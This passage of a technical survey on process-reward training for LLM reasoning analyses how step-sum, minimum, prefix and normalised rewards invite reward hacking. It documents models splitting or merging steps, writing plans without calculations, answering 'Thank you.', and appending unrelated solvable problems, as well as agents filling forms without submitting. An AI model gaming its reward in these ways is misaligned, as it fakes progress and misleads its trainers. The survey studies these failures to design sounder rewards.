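| 5 | Solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Without the baseline, an update based on the summed return encourages all three thinking steps of this wrong answer and discourages all six solution steps, including the two that scored well. After enough of these updates, the model writes plans but no calculations. The proposed return discourages every step, most strongly step 5, which contains the first error.

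Summing step rewards can favor a shorter chain. In this example, the first three steps total 2.71 but the whole chain totals 2.54, so the model gains by stopping early.

### Crediting the worst step

The proposed method, PURE, carries the minimum rule over from best-of-N selection. If $w$ is the worst step in the chain, the one with the lowest score, the return is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(p_t, \ldots, p_T) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

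The value of the chain is the score of its worst step. The steps that led to that step share the credit or blame, and the steps after it get none. The return always stays within the range of a single step's score, however long the chain is.

The team did not have to rewrite the training program. They multiplied each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores and let the program add up the results as usual:

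$$p_i^* = \frac{e^{-p_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{-p_j/\tau}}\; p_i$$

The weights sum to 1. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the worst step's weight approaches 1 and the other weights approach 0, which gives the return above. The nine-step table uses $\tau = 1$, and most of the training runs used $\tau = 0.1$.

*Stop Summation* reports results for three Qwen2.5 base models. One training version used only PRM scores, another used only an answer checker, and a third used PRM scores throughout and the checker on about 800 of the 8,000 problems. The figures are average percentage accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks.

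| Model | Before training | PRM only | Checker only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Combining PRM scores by their minimum thus did about as well as the checker and reached the same accuracy with around 30% as many training steps. The mixed version's lead is less secure than it looks, because 4.5 of the 5.0 points by which it beat the checker on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from AMC23, a set of only 40 competition problems. The team also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which inflates the results of all the trained models.

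With ordinary summation, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, with or without the checker. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Runs that used the minimum instead of the sum stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

Using the minimum step reward delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it when the PRM was the only source of reward. At training step 270, the PRM's rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The team saw this in every run without the checker.

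### Only thinking, one step, no steps

*Stop Summation* sorts the reward hacking into three cases, which differ in what happened to the number of steps.

In the first case, the model only thinks. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, one trained model wrote seven steps with headings such as "Convert Cotangent Terms to Tangent Terms". Each step described a sensible operation, but none carried it out or produced a number. The nine-step example predicts this behavior. Scoring a chain by its minimum step score does not rule it out either. The lowest score in the nine-step example is −0.70, but the lowest among its three thinking steps is 0.75, so an answer that stopped after the thinking would still score higher than the full chain. The new return improves on this by giving the thinking steps no credit when they lead to a failed solution.

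In the second case, the model puts everything into a single step. The cause was a baseline that the team tried and rejected. It subtracted the average reward per step in the other answers, $b$, once for every step:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \left( p_i^* - b \right)$$

Suppose the other answers each earn a total of 0.8 over four steps, so that $b$ is 0.2. An answer with the same total has an advantage at its first step of 0 if it has four steps, −0.8 if it has eight, and +0.6 if it has one. Under the minimum, the total reward doesn't grow with the number of steps, but the amount subtracted does. The model learned to stop writing the blank lines that marked the ends of its steps.

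Adding up terms over steps can therefore shorten chains as well as lengthen them. Here each extra step added roughly $-b$, and the chains shrank to one step. If the answers in a group had negative totals, $b$ would also be negative, and the same formula would favour more steps.

The number of steps collapsed, but the number of tokens did not. In the published example, the model had to find the median of a triangle. It set up coordinates, found a midpoint and calculated a distance, but its answer was √545, or about 23.3, instead of 30. Because the solution contained no blank lines, the PRM gave it a single score as one step and had no chance to locate the error.

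The version the team kept subtracts a single amount from each token's return, however many steps follow. It computes that amount by dividing by the fixed maximum answer length, 8,192 tokens, rather than by the answer's own length.

In the third case, the model writes no solution. It answers "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or leaves the answer empty. The PRM can't detect that nothing will follow. A harmless opening line scores well because it contains no error, and as the only step, it is also the lowest-scoring one. Runs without the answer checker eventually ended this way. The checker gives such answers no reward, and using it on a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable.

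The checker also caused a length problem. In one run on Qwen2.5-7B, the team doubled the weight of the PRM scores, and training collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, only wrong answers were long and repetitive, which did no harm. At step 361, some long, repetitive answers passed the checker and earned the full reward, and within five updates the model was repeating itself everywhere. The team tried giving such answers no reward, but the model switched to near-synonyms that the repetition test did not catch.

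### Rewarding everything before the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* proposes VPPO, a method that rewards the text before the first error in a wrong answer (the *good prefix*) instead of adding up PRM scores. The team had found that on 8 of the 30 problems in a 2025 competition set, a model failed in all 32 attempts but reached a right answer when it continued from at least one of its good prefixes.

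The model writes its solution under the headings "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and a program splits the text at these headings. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) scores each step, and the first step to score below 0.8 counts as the first error. In a correct solution, every token has a return of 1. In an incorrect one, tokens before the first error have a return of 0.5, and all later tokens have a return of 0. Training then subtracts the group's average from these returns.

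The number of steps in the prefix does not change the return of its tokens, but the placement of the step markers determines where the prefix ends. Suppose a wrong answer opens with 200 tokens of sound steps, followed by a step of 120 tokens that goes wrong only in its last quarter. All 120 tokens of that step get a return of 0. If the model instead splits them into four steps of 30 tokens, the first three are correct and the good prefix grows to 290 tokens. With a group average of 0.3, the advantage of the 90 tokens in those three steps rises from −0.3 to +0.2, although the wording and the error are the same.

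The models learned to split their solutions into more steps, and the average number of steps rose substantially during training. On an algebra problem about inverse functions, a model trained this way used 26 steps, while a model trained with the repaired reward used 4. The longer solution had separate steps for "Solve for $a$", "Substitute $a$" and writing down the final answer. Both solutions were correct. VPPO rewards prefixes only in wrong answers, so the splitting had spread to answers where it earned no reward.

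The repair removes the reward from the end of the good prefix, for as many tokens as the prompt contains. A prefix shorter than the prompt earns nothing. With a prompt of 100 tokens, the split in the example still moves the end of the rewarded text from token 100 to token 190, but all of that text belongs to the sound steps at the start. The three small steps cut from the faulty one lie between tokens 201 and 290 and earn nothing, so training no longer encourages the split directly. A shorter prompt gives weaker protection. With 60 tokens, for example, the first 30 tokens of those small steps would still earn the reward.

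The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem. Before training, the model scored 20.2%.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong answer only (GRPO) | 33.7 |
| Answer mixed with the mean step score | 31.8 |
| Answer, plus credit for the fraction of correct steps | 32.4 |
| VPPO, whole good prefix | 34.4 |
| VPPO, prefix cut by a tenth of the answer's length | 34.5 |
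| VPPO, prefix cut by 200 tokens | 34.9 |
| VPPO, prefix cut by the prompt's length | 35.4 |

Step inflation did far less damage here than in the runs of Gao and colleagues. Even when the whole prefix was rewarded, the model did better than with plain GRPO, probably because a right answer always earned twice as much reward as a good prefix. The two rewards that divide by the number of steps did worse than plain GRPO on this model.

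VPPO also does not divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which accounts for part of its lead. GRPO without that division reaches 34.0%, reducing the lead from 1.7 to 1.4 points. The corresponding leads are 1.0 points on Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 on Qwen3-4B, a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

*Save the Good Prefix* lists the step markers among its limitations because the method "still fundamentally depends on this step format". The team does not expect the length of the prompt to be the best cut in general, and they call for a more principled way to deal with step inflation.

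### Splitting and padding under each repair

The two earlier examples for the aggregation rules can also test these repairs. In the splitting example, two steps scored at 0.81 become four scored at 0.9. In the padding example, a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 gains two restatements scored at 0.95 before its last step. The table shows the total reward before and after each change, excluding the success reward and with $\eta = 0.85$ for Clip.

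| Reward | Splitting | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.62 → 3.60 | 2.30 → 4.20 |
| Clip | −0.08 → 0 | −0.35 → −0.35 |
| Delta | 0.81 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| Clip, then Delta | −0.04 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| PURE, exact minimum | 0.81 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| PURE, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.81 → 0.90 | 0.51 → 0.52 |

Every repair keeps the total constant, or nearly so, under padding. They all still reward splitting, but the gain is now small and bounded. If the PRM gave each half the original 0.81 instead of 0.9, splitting would not change the total under Delta or PURE, and Clip's penalty would double from −0.08 to −0.16.

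Clip can push a model towards step collapse because no step can receive a reward above zero, so the safest chain is one with few steps. Delta has some protection against this because it gives no reward for the last step, so a one-step solution receives no PRM reward.

PURE's total rises slightly under padding because its minimum is softened. At a temperature of 0.1, each restatement shifts a little weight away from the worst step. Two restatements hardly change the total, but a hundred would raise it from 0.51 to 0.74. A lower temperature would reduce this effect. In a short comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, however, temperatures of 0.01 and 1 both gave an average accuracy of 42.8%, against 45.6% at 0.1. The figures for 0.1 are identical to those given elsewhere for a different version of the training, so one of the two sets may be mislabeled.

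VPPO has no total to compare, but the padding example shows that it can still reward restatements. The step scored at 0.5 counts as the first error, so restatements after it get no reward. Restatements before it are part of the good prefix, and their tokens get the same return as tokens in useful steps.

This rewards the model for putting off a hard step. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of getting the decisive step right, and the final answer depends only on that step. The tokens of the attempt have an expected return of 0.3. The tokens of a restatement written just before the attempt have a return of 1 if it succeeds and 0.5 if it fails, for an expected return of 0.65. With the shortened prefix, a restatement that close to the error gets nothing when the attempt fails, so its expected return also drops to 0.3. The model would then gain from stalling only if it wrote more filler than the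 cut removes. The published measurements count steps, not filler, so they don't show whether any model learned to do that.

### Agents that collect step rewards

The same problem arises with agents, which are models that use tools over many turns. Verma (2026) warns in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that web agents rewarded for each step learn to keep filling in form fields without ever submitting the form, but gives no measurements.

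In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), video-editing agents earned rewards at each turn for good conduct, such as inspecting the footage or reflecting on a result. With a fixed weight on these rewards, 44.1% of attempts ran out of room before the agent delivered anything, compared with 0.3% under an outcome reward alone. After update 30, the step rewards kept rising while the outcome reward fell. To counter this, the team lowered the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, so that the step rewards guided only the early training.

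*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a rule close to Clip. Its agents could earn a reward for repeated attempts at a fix by just rerunning the same test command. The team added a score of −1 for each tool call that matches a known trick of this kind and 0 for every other call, so an agent can't gain from that score by making more calls.

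## Training runs with length-normalised step rewards

Dividing the sum of step scores by the number of steps removes the extra reward for adding steps of the same quality, but a model can still raise the mean by splitting a step into safer pieces or adding lines that score above the average. Two rewards of this kind in *Save the Good Prefix* did worse than plain GRPO. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of dividing by the number of steps on the same model. The model wrote more and more steps under one and ended up writing a single step under the other.

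### Four rewards from one PRM

The team built its PRM without reference answers. A larger model checked every solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. The team then trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write checks that matched those labels. Team members also labelled 788 steps themselves and agreed with the majority vote on 89% of them. The PRM comments on each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution.

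Qwen2.5-Math-7B was first trained on 113,000 worked solutions to put each step between a pair of tags, so its own tags set where each step began and ended. It was then trained with GRPO on 17,000 problems, with 16 solutions to each.

Let $y$ be the PRM's final verdict, 1 for a solution it accepts and 0 for one it rejects, and suppose it marks $k$ of the $n$ steps correct. Rahman and colleagues compared four rewards:

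- The *verdict-only* reward is $y$.
- The *step-augmented* reward is $0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$.
- *Selective advantage* computes the advantage from $y$ but withholds it from some tokens. Correct steps keep a positive advantage, incorrect steps keep a negative one, and all other tokens get zero.
- The *global step-reward* gives each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps. The resulting advantage has a weight of 0.2, and the verdict-only advantage has a weight of 0.8.

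The table shows average accuracy on MATH-500 and two sets of 30 competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The paper gives the result for the step-augmented reward only in a chart.

| Reward | How step verdicts enter | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker, no PRM | Not at all | 38 |
| Verdict only | Only through the final verdict | 41.13 |
| Step-augmented | Fraction of correct steps | Lowest of the four PRM rewards |
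| Global step-reward | ±1 divided by the number of steps | 41.19 |
| Selective advantage | Choice of tokens to reward or penalise | 44.0 |

Selective advantage's lead of 2.9 points is uncertain because it amounts to only two or three AIME problems, each of which moves this average by 1.1 points. The paper's main results also list scores of 85.4%, 30.0% and 20.0% for the verdict-only reward on the same three sets. These average 45.1%, so the 41.13% probably comes from a different checkpoint or sampling method. Replacing the PRM with one that judges steps without commenting on them lowered the verdict-only result to 34.0%, a bigger change than switching between any of the three better rewards.

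Even the verdict-only reward could be exploited by adding text. In early runs, the model attempted the problem and then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. One solution answered 2.5 to a question about walking speeds (the right answer was 204), then multiplied a small matrix by −½. The PRM judged the matrix problem and gave the full reward. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The team stopped this by rejecting any output with more than one answer or any text after the answer.

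### From 19 steps to 39

A model can raise $k/n$, the fraction of steps the PRM marks correct, by splitting steps while leaving every error in the solution. If the PRM marks three of four steps correct, the fraction is 0.75. Splitting each of the three correct steps in two raises it to six out of seven, or 0.857, as long as both halves pass. Cutting the faulty step into four lines, three of them sound, also gives six out of seven. Splitting can raise the fraction unless every step is already marked correct.

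The change adds only 0.043 to the total reward, against 0.6 for a favourable verdict, but GRPO can magnify it by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that the PRM rejects all 16 solutions to a problem, and that 15 have a fraction of 0.75 while one has reached 0.857 by splitting steps. The standard deviation is then tiny, and the split solution gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as the only right answer among 16 would get from an answer checker. If the PRM accepts four of the 16 solutions instead, the same split raises a rejected solution's advantage only from −0.58 to −0.42. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, most of the pressure to split comes from problems on which every solution gets the same verdict.

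Rahman and colleagues print two of the model's solutions to the same problem, one from training step 80 and one from training step 270. The problem asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70, but the earlier one takes 19 steps and the later one takes 39. In the earlier solution, the model converts 17 to ordinary notation in one step. In the later one, it uses three lines, first saying that it will consider the number, then writing it as 1 · b + 7, and then simplifying this to b + 7.

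The later solution also wrongly includes 14 in its list of divisors of 56 greater than 16, then takes two more steps to discard it. If the PRM marks only that line incorrect, the error lowers the reward by 0.4/39, or about 0.010. In a 19-step solution, it would have lowered the reward by 0.021. Extra steps therefore reduce the penalty for each error as well as earning credit themselves.

One pair of solutions could be unrepresentative, but the average number of steps and the training reward also rose together throughout the run. The other rewards did not show the same steady rise. Since this reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four, its increase during training reflected inflated fractions more than improved solutions.

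### Ending with one step

The global step-reward comes from *RL Tango* (2025), which trains a solver and a checker in alternation. The checker writes "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, and step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps earns

$$r_k = \frac{c_k}{K}, \qquad c_k \in \{+1, -1\}$$

The stated purpose of dividing by $K$ is to remove any bias towards a particular number of steps, so that the model can fit the number of steps to the problem. It succeeds on the raw totals, since a fully correct solution earns 1 whether it has one step or forty.

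The trouble starts when the program turns these rewards into advantages. It pools the rewards of all steps from all solutions to a problem, computes their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, normalises each step's reward with them, and then adds up the results from the current step to the end:

$$A_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K} \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In an invented example, two solutions are both fully correct, but one has a single step with a reward of 1 and the other has four steps with a reward of 0.25 each. The mean over the five steps is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The single step has an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.3 = +2. Each of the four steps contributes (0.25 − 0.4)/0.3 = −0.5, and these add up to an advantage of −2 at the first of them. Training would make the first solution more likely and the second less likely, although the checker marked every step in both as correct.

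In general, the advantage at a solution's first step is

$$A_1 = \frac{C - K\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $C$ is the sum of the solution's step rewards. The division by $K$ has made $C$ independent of the step count, but the subtraction brings the count back in. Each further step costs $\mu/\sigma$. The per-step baseline that *Stop Summation* tried and rejected led to one-step answers for the same reason. If the program added up each solution's rewards first and normalised the totals afterwards, the two invented solutions would have equal advantages at their first steps.

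The direction of the bias depends on how often the model's steps are correct. If both invented solutions were wrong at every step, the rewards would be −1 and −0.25, the mean would be −0.4, and the advantages would swap, with +2 for the four-step solution and −2 for the one-step solution. Training therefore favours more steps when most steps are wrong and fewer when most are right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 79% of MATH-500 before this stage of training, so most of its steps were probably correct.

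A rare one-step solution can get a very large boost. Suppose 15 of the 16 solutions to a problem have four correct steps each and the other has one. The single step's advantage is 7.7, or 1.5 after multiplying by the weight of 0.2, while the other 15 solutions each get about −0.1 at their first step. These advantages are the whole signal when all the verdicts agree, because the verdict-only part then contributes nothing.

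In the experiments of Rahman and colleagues, the model collapsed to solutions with a single pair of tags. They attribute this to one step earning 1/1 while several steps earn diluted rewards. That explanation is incomplete, because the diluted rewards add up to the same total and the difference comes from the subtraction. They also found a weakness in the PRM that further encouraged the collapse. When a solution was written as one block, the PRM still divided it into several implied steps and usually marked the first one correct. The program counted one step and one favourable mark, so a solution could earn the full step reward even if it went wrong later.

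None of this shows that the original runs collapsed. *RL Tango* reports an average relative improvement of 25.5% over training on answers alone, across five competition-level benchmarks. Its checker keeps learning and loses reward if its step numbering does not match the solution's, whereas the PRM in the later study was fixed. A checker that learns to follow the solver's numbering protects a solution written as one block less, but it does not change the subtraction.

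### Selective advantage and the missing penalties

Selective advantage does not divide by the number of steps, but it also produced step inflation, and the step count kept growing throughout training. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the PRM, which struggled with long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect. As a result, they write, most steps kept their advantage and the selection had almost no effect.

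That account fits accepted solutions, but in a rejected solution, a step marked correct loses its penalty. A long rejected solution therefore avoids most of the penalty if the PRM marks few of its steps incorrect. Suppose a rejected solution has 400 tokens, of which 100 belong to the one step marked incorrect. Only those 100 tokens carry a negative advantage. If the extra length leads the PRM to mark that step correct too, no token carries a negative advantage, and the model receives no penalty for a wrong answer.

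The paper says that two failures, the collapse under the global step-reward and the unlimited growth under selective advantage, occur "without step penalties". This wording suggests that the runs with accuracies of 41.19% and 44.0% used some penalty on the number of steps. The paper does not give a formula for the penalty or compare runs with and without it, so its effect is unknown. A penalty for each step would limit growth under selective advantage, but it would push the global step-reward further towards a single step. The global step-reward would instead need a penalty for too few steps.

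### The length term in GRPO's loss

A second kind of division was at work in all these runs: GRPO's division of each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Apart from the terms that limit the size of each update, an answer of $L$ tokens contributes

$$\frac{\rho_1 A_1 + \rho_2 A_2 + \cdots + \rho_L A_L}{L}$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$, and $\rho_t$ is its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer.

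Dividing by $L$ corrects a mistake less strongly when the answer is longer, so the formula favours long wrong answers as well as short right ones. *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), with correcting a length bias in this normalisation.

This division is by token count, so splitting a solution into more lines earns no extra reward. But it can add to the growth under selective advantage. In the example of the rejected solution, the faulty step takes up 100 of 400 tokens, so its combined weight is a quarter of the advantage. If the model adds 400 tokens of harmless text that the PRM passes, the extra tokens are not penalised, and the weight on the faulty step falls to an eighth.

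### Dividing a reward by tokens

Jiang and colleagues tested several ways of dividing a reward by length in tokens. They did not use step scores. Their reward depends on *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. They had noticed that entropy falls more often and more sharply in correct reasoning than in incorrect reasoning, so they rewarded the falls. With $\mathcal{H}_t$ as the entropy at token $t$ and $T$ as the number of tokens in the reasoning, the score is

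$$\frac{1}{\log(T+1)} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max(\mathcal{H}_{t-1} - \mathcal{H}_t - 0.01,\ 0)$$

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 plus 0.3 times this score, up to a maximum of 1.5. A wrong answer in the proper format earns 0.1.

The plain sum would grow with every further token, so the team divided it. They argue that dividing by $T$ would be unfair to hard problems, because it would require the same fall in entropy per token however much exploration a problem needs. The table compares three divisors on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, using figures averaged over five benchmarks, four of them in mathematics.

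| Training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 6,818 |
| GRPO with an answer checker | 64.2 | 7,240 |
| Entropy reward divided by $T$ | 48.6 | 2,063 |
| Entropy reward divided by $\sqrt{T}$ | 53.3 | 3,314 |
| Entropy reward divided by $\log(T+1)$ | 68.4 | 5,450 |

Dividing the sum of step rewards by the answer's full length made the model worse than it was before training. Its answers shrank to less than a third of their former length, and accuracy fell by 14 points. This is the clearest case of length normalisation harming a model by favouring brevity. The division produces an average reward per token, which a model can raise by leaving out passages that earn little reward, including ones it needs. The comparison has no run with the undivided sum, so it does not test the prediction that such a reward would lengthen answers.

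The 68.4% result with the logarithm is harder to interpret. It is the best of four runs, which averaged 66.1%. It also comes from the complete method, which includes a second training phase that gives answers a higher reward if they are shorter than the other answers to the same problem. After the first phase alone, accuracy was 66.8% and the average answer had 6,625 tokens, so most of the shortening happened in the second phase.

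Dividing by the logarithm of length also does little to normalise the score. If a model goes from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens while entropy falls at the same rate per token, the score rises by 83%. The ceiling of 0.5 on the entropy bonus is what limits the reward. After the first phase, answers to GSM8K problems, which also served as the training set, averaged 1,612 tokens, with falls in entropy that totalled about 281. Such an answer scores about 38, and 0.3 times that is more than 11, far above the ceiling. By these figures, nearly every right answer would earn the same 1.5, and the entropy bonus would have almost no influence. Dividing by the square root of length would also take this answer to the ceiling, yet that version did 15 points worse, so the published settings do not fully explain the ranking.

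Rewarding falls in entropy and ignoring rises has the loophole that Khabibullaev and Dandekar proved for bonuses that count only gains. A model could earn more by repeatedly becoming uncertain and then certain again. Jiang and colleagues checked for this on GSM8K and reported that the total of the rises stayed about equal to the total of the falls. The totals must be about equal in any long answer because, apart from the small threshold, they differ only by the gap between the first and last values. They also found that entropy changed direction less often, 610 times per answer after full training compared with 1,013 after plain GRPO. But the answers had also become shorter, and the rate per token was 0.46 after full training and 0.44 after plain GRPO. These results show no increase in total cycling, but they do not rule out a slight increase per token.

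### Comparing the same step across answers

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRaR, which normalises without using length by comparing each step with the step of the same number in other answers to the problem. SRaR uses a checklist, with seven or eight items for most problems, that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote from right and wrong solutions. Some items describe a necessary part of the working, and others describe a typical mistake or an especially good idea. One item, for example, is whether the solution multiplies two given equations to obtain 12.

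A judge model decides which items apply to a solution and which step each one belongs to. When both the judge and human annotators named a step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. Each item adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and the total for step $k$ of answer $i$ is $d_{k,i}$. The program then computes

$$\bar{d}_{k,i} = \frac{d_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation for step $k$ across the answers with a checklist item in that step. Every token of the step receives this value on top of an advantage based mainly on the final answer. If all the answers do equally well at step 2, its tokens get no extra reward.

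The team switched off Qwen3-8B's thinking mode and trained the model with and without this normalisation. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.02 |
| Answer checker, no checklist | 67.85 |
| SRaR without normalisation | 56.76 |
| SRaR | 72.53 |

Without the normalisation, the model put all its reasoning under the heading "Step 1". In the published example, it wrote more than 4,000 tokens there, with repeated checks and restatements, before giving the right answer. On one of the six benchmarks, Minerva Math, its score fell from 55.51 before training to 49.26 after.

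The way the program assigns reward to tokens explains the collapse. Suppose a solution meets four checklist items worth 0.2 each, one in each of its four steps. Every token then gets 0.2. If the model removes three of the headings, all four items belong to the same step and every token gets 0.8, even though the checklist total is still 0.8.

Comparing steps across answers removes the reward for packing all items into one step once every answer does so, because one-step answers that meet the same items all get zero. An answer that packs while most others do not is still rewarded. Suppose that seven of eight answers earn 0.2 in step 1 and the eighth packs everything into that step and earns 0.8. After normalisation, every token of the packed answer gets +2.65, and the first steps of the others get −0.38. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent packing, but expect packing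 to make the reward coarser "rather than inflate the reward". By this calculation, packing does inflate the reward as long as most other answers spread their items over several steps.

The full method kept producing multi-step solutions, but they averaged only 3.6 steps on AIME 2025 and 1.6 on Minerva Math. A single step could therefore hold a long stretch of reasoning, so step counts would be a poor measure of padding within steps.

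The team did measure one form of such padding, in which a model keeps correcting and rechecking itself. On AIME 2025, the model used an average of 0.9 self-correcting phrases per answer before training. This rose to 25.4 after training with an earlier method, Rubrics as Rewards, which merges the checklist into one score for the whole answer. With SRaR, which credits steps separately, the average was 14.8, lower but still well above the level before training. The team also classed 48.1% of answers as looping under the earlier method and 26.5% under SRaR. The share was 56.8% before training, when self-correcting phrases were rare, because the definition of looping also covers repeated headings and paragraphs. The earlier method therefore changed the kind of repetition more than the amount.

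### The change that paid under each normalisation

Three of these studies used "normalise" to mean different operations. The two rewards in *ScalePRM* that divide by the number of steps failed in opposite directions because of what came after the division. The last column of the table separates results observed in the training runs from those implied only by the formula.

| Reward or loss | Normalisation | Change that paid | Evidence |
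|---|---|---|---|
| Step-augmented | Correct steps divided by all steps | Splitting steps, or adding lines that pass | Step counts rose in training |
| Global step-reward | Step rewards divided by the number of steps, then by a pooled standard deviation | Merging everything into one step | Solutions fell to one step |
| Selective advantage | None by number of steps | Splitting or adding steps | Step counts kept rising |
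| GRPO's loss | Each answer's total divided by its tokens | Adding text to wrong answers | Formula only |
| Entropy reward, linear | Sum divided by tokens | Deleting text with little change in entropy | Answers shrank and accuracy fell |
| Entropy reward, logarithmic | Sum divided by the logarithm of tokens | Adding text, up to the ceiling | Formula only; trained answers became shorter |
| SRaR, normalisation removed | None | Merging everything into one step | Solutions fell to one step |
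| SRaR | Each step compared across answers | Merging, while other answers do not | Formula only; several steps remained |

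## Training runs with rewards meant not to depend on the number of steps

Dividing by length did not stop models from raising their reward by changing the number of steps. Other teams have tried to design rewards that extra steps either lower or leave unchanged. They reward progress, reward a run of similar steps only once, subtract a penalty for each extra step, or multiply bounded scores instead of adding them. Most of the published runs kept or improved accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model found a new way to raise its reward by rearranging its text. The examples of splitting, merging and padding below are therefore calculated from the reward formulas, except where a team measured the effect in training.

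### Paying for progress

Setlur and colleagues trained Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on the progress rewards they had proposed. Their update credits step $t$ with

$$U_t + \alpha\,(V_t - V_{t-1})$$

where $U_t$ is the chance that the model in training reaches the right answer after step $t$, $V_t$ is the same chance for the prover, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress.

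The team also tried adding $V_t$ itself instead of the difference. The model then learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 members can form, it wrote that line and set up the correct formula, but answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. The opening line earned a reward under $V_t$ but would have earned almost none under the difference.

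Both rewards should lead to the same update if training compares all possible next steps, because $V_{t-1}$ is the same for each of them. In practice, training samples only some of these steps, and a positive reward can reinforce a useless step before the model has tried a better one.

With progress rewards, both models ended up over 7% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and they learned about six times as fast. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models. A prover identical to the model in training adds nothing to the outcome reward, and a very strong one can succeed from almost any point, so it hardly distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

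The rewards of a whole chain telescope, but this update credits each step only with its own progress, so the protection against splitting and merging is incomplete. Suppose two steps each raise the prover's chance by 0.2. Each of their tokens gets a progress credit of 0.2, but if the model merges the steps, each token gets 0.4. Splitting a harmful step into two equally harmful ones halves the penalty on each token. The main results cover accuracy and speed of learning, not step counts, so they don't show whether the models exploited this.

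### Paying only for a new best

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a stricter measure of progress. Their method, SWAP, pays for a step only if it makes the correct answer more likely than it was at any earlier point:

$$\Delta_k = \max\left(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\right)$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the correct answer after $k$ steps, and $\ell_0$ is the value before the first step. The values in this example are invented.

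| Step | $\ell_k$ | Change | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | −2.0 | – | – |
| 1. Finds a useful equation | −1.2 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2. Doubts the equation | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3. Repeats step 1 | −1.2 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 4. Solves the equation | −0.3 | +0.9 | 0.9 |

The repeated step gets no reward because it only restores the earlier best. A bonus for every gain would give it 0.3, the loophole that Khabibullaev and Dandekar described. When only new bests are rewarded, the total can never exceed the gap between the starting value and the best value reached.

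The model has little control over where its steps end, because a program ends each step at the first line break after about 350 tokens and allows at most 25 steps. Adding line breaks therefore hardly changes the number of steps, though a model could still avoid the cuts by writing no line breaks.

SWAP also penalises long answers. An answer of $L$ tokens that exceeds the median length of the correct answers in its group, $L_{\text{target}}$, receives a total penalty of

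$$P = \frac{L - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}$$

The program divides this penalty among the steps and gives the largest shares to those that contributed least. A 6,000-token answer with a target of 4,000 tokens loses 0.5 in total, however many steps it has. The step rewards count only in correct answers.

The number of steps can still have an effect when the program turns these rewards into advantages. As with the global step-reward from *RL Tango*, the program subtracts an average from every step's reward before adding them up. Each additional step then lowers the total if the average is positive, and raises it if penalties have made the average negative. Since steps have a nearly fixed size in tokens, this would mainly affect the length of the text, not its line breaks.

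Li and colleagues compared several versions on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The table gives averages over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 9,988 |
| Outcome reward, length penalty on the whole answer | 42.6 | 5,146 |
| Outcome and progress, no length penalty | 45.7 | 6,613 |
| Outcome and progress, fixed charge per step | 42.7 | 2,930 |
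| Outcome and progress, penalty spread evenly | 46.3 | 5,499 |
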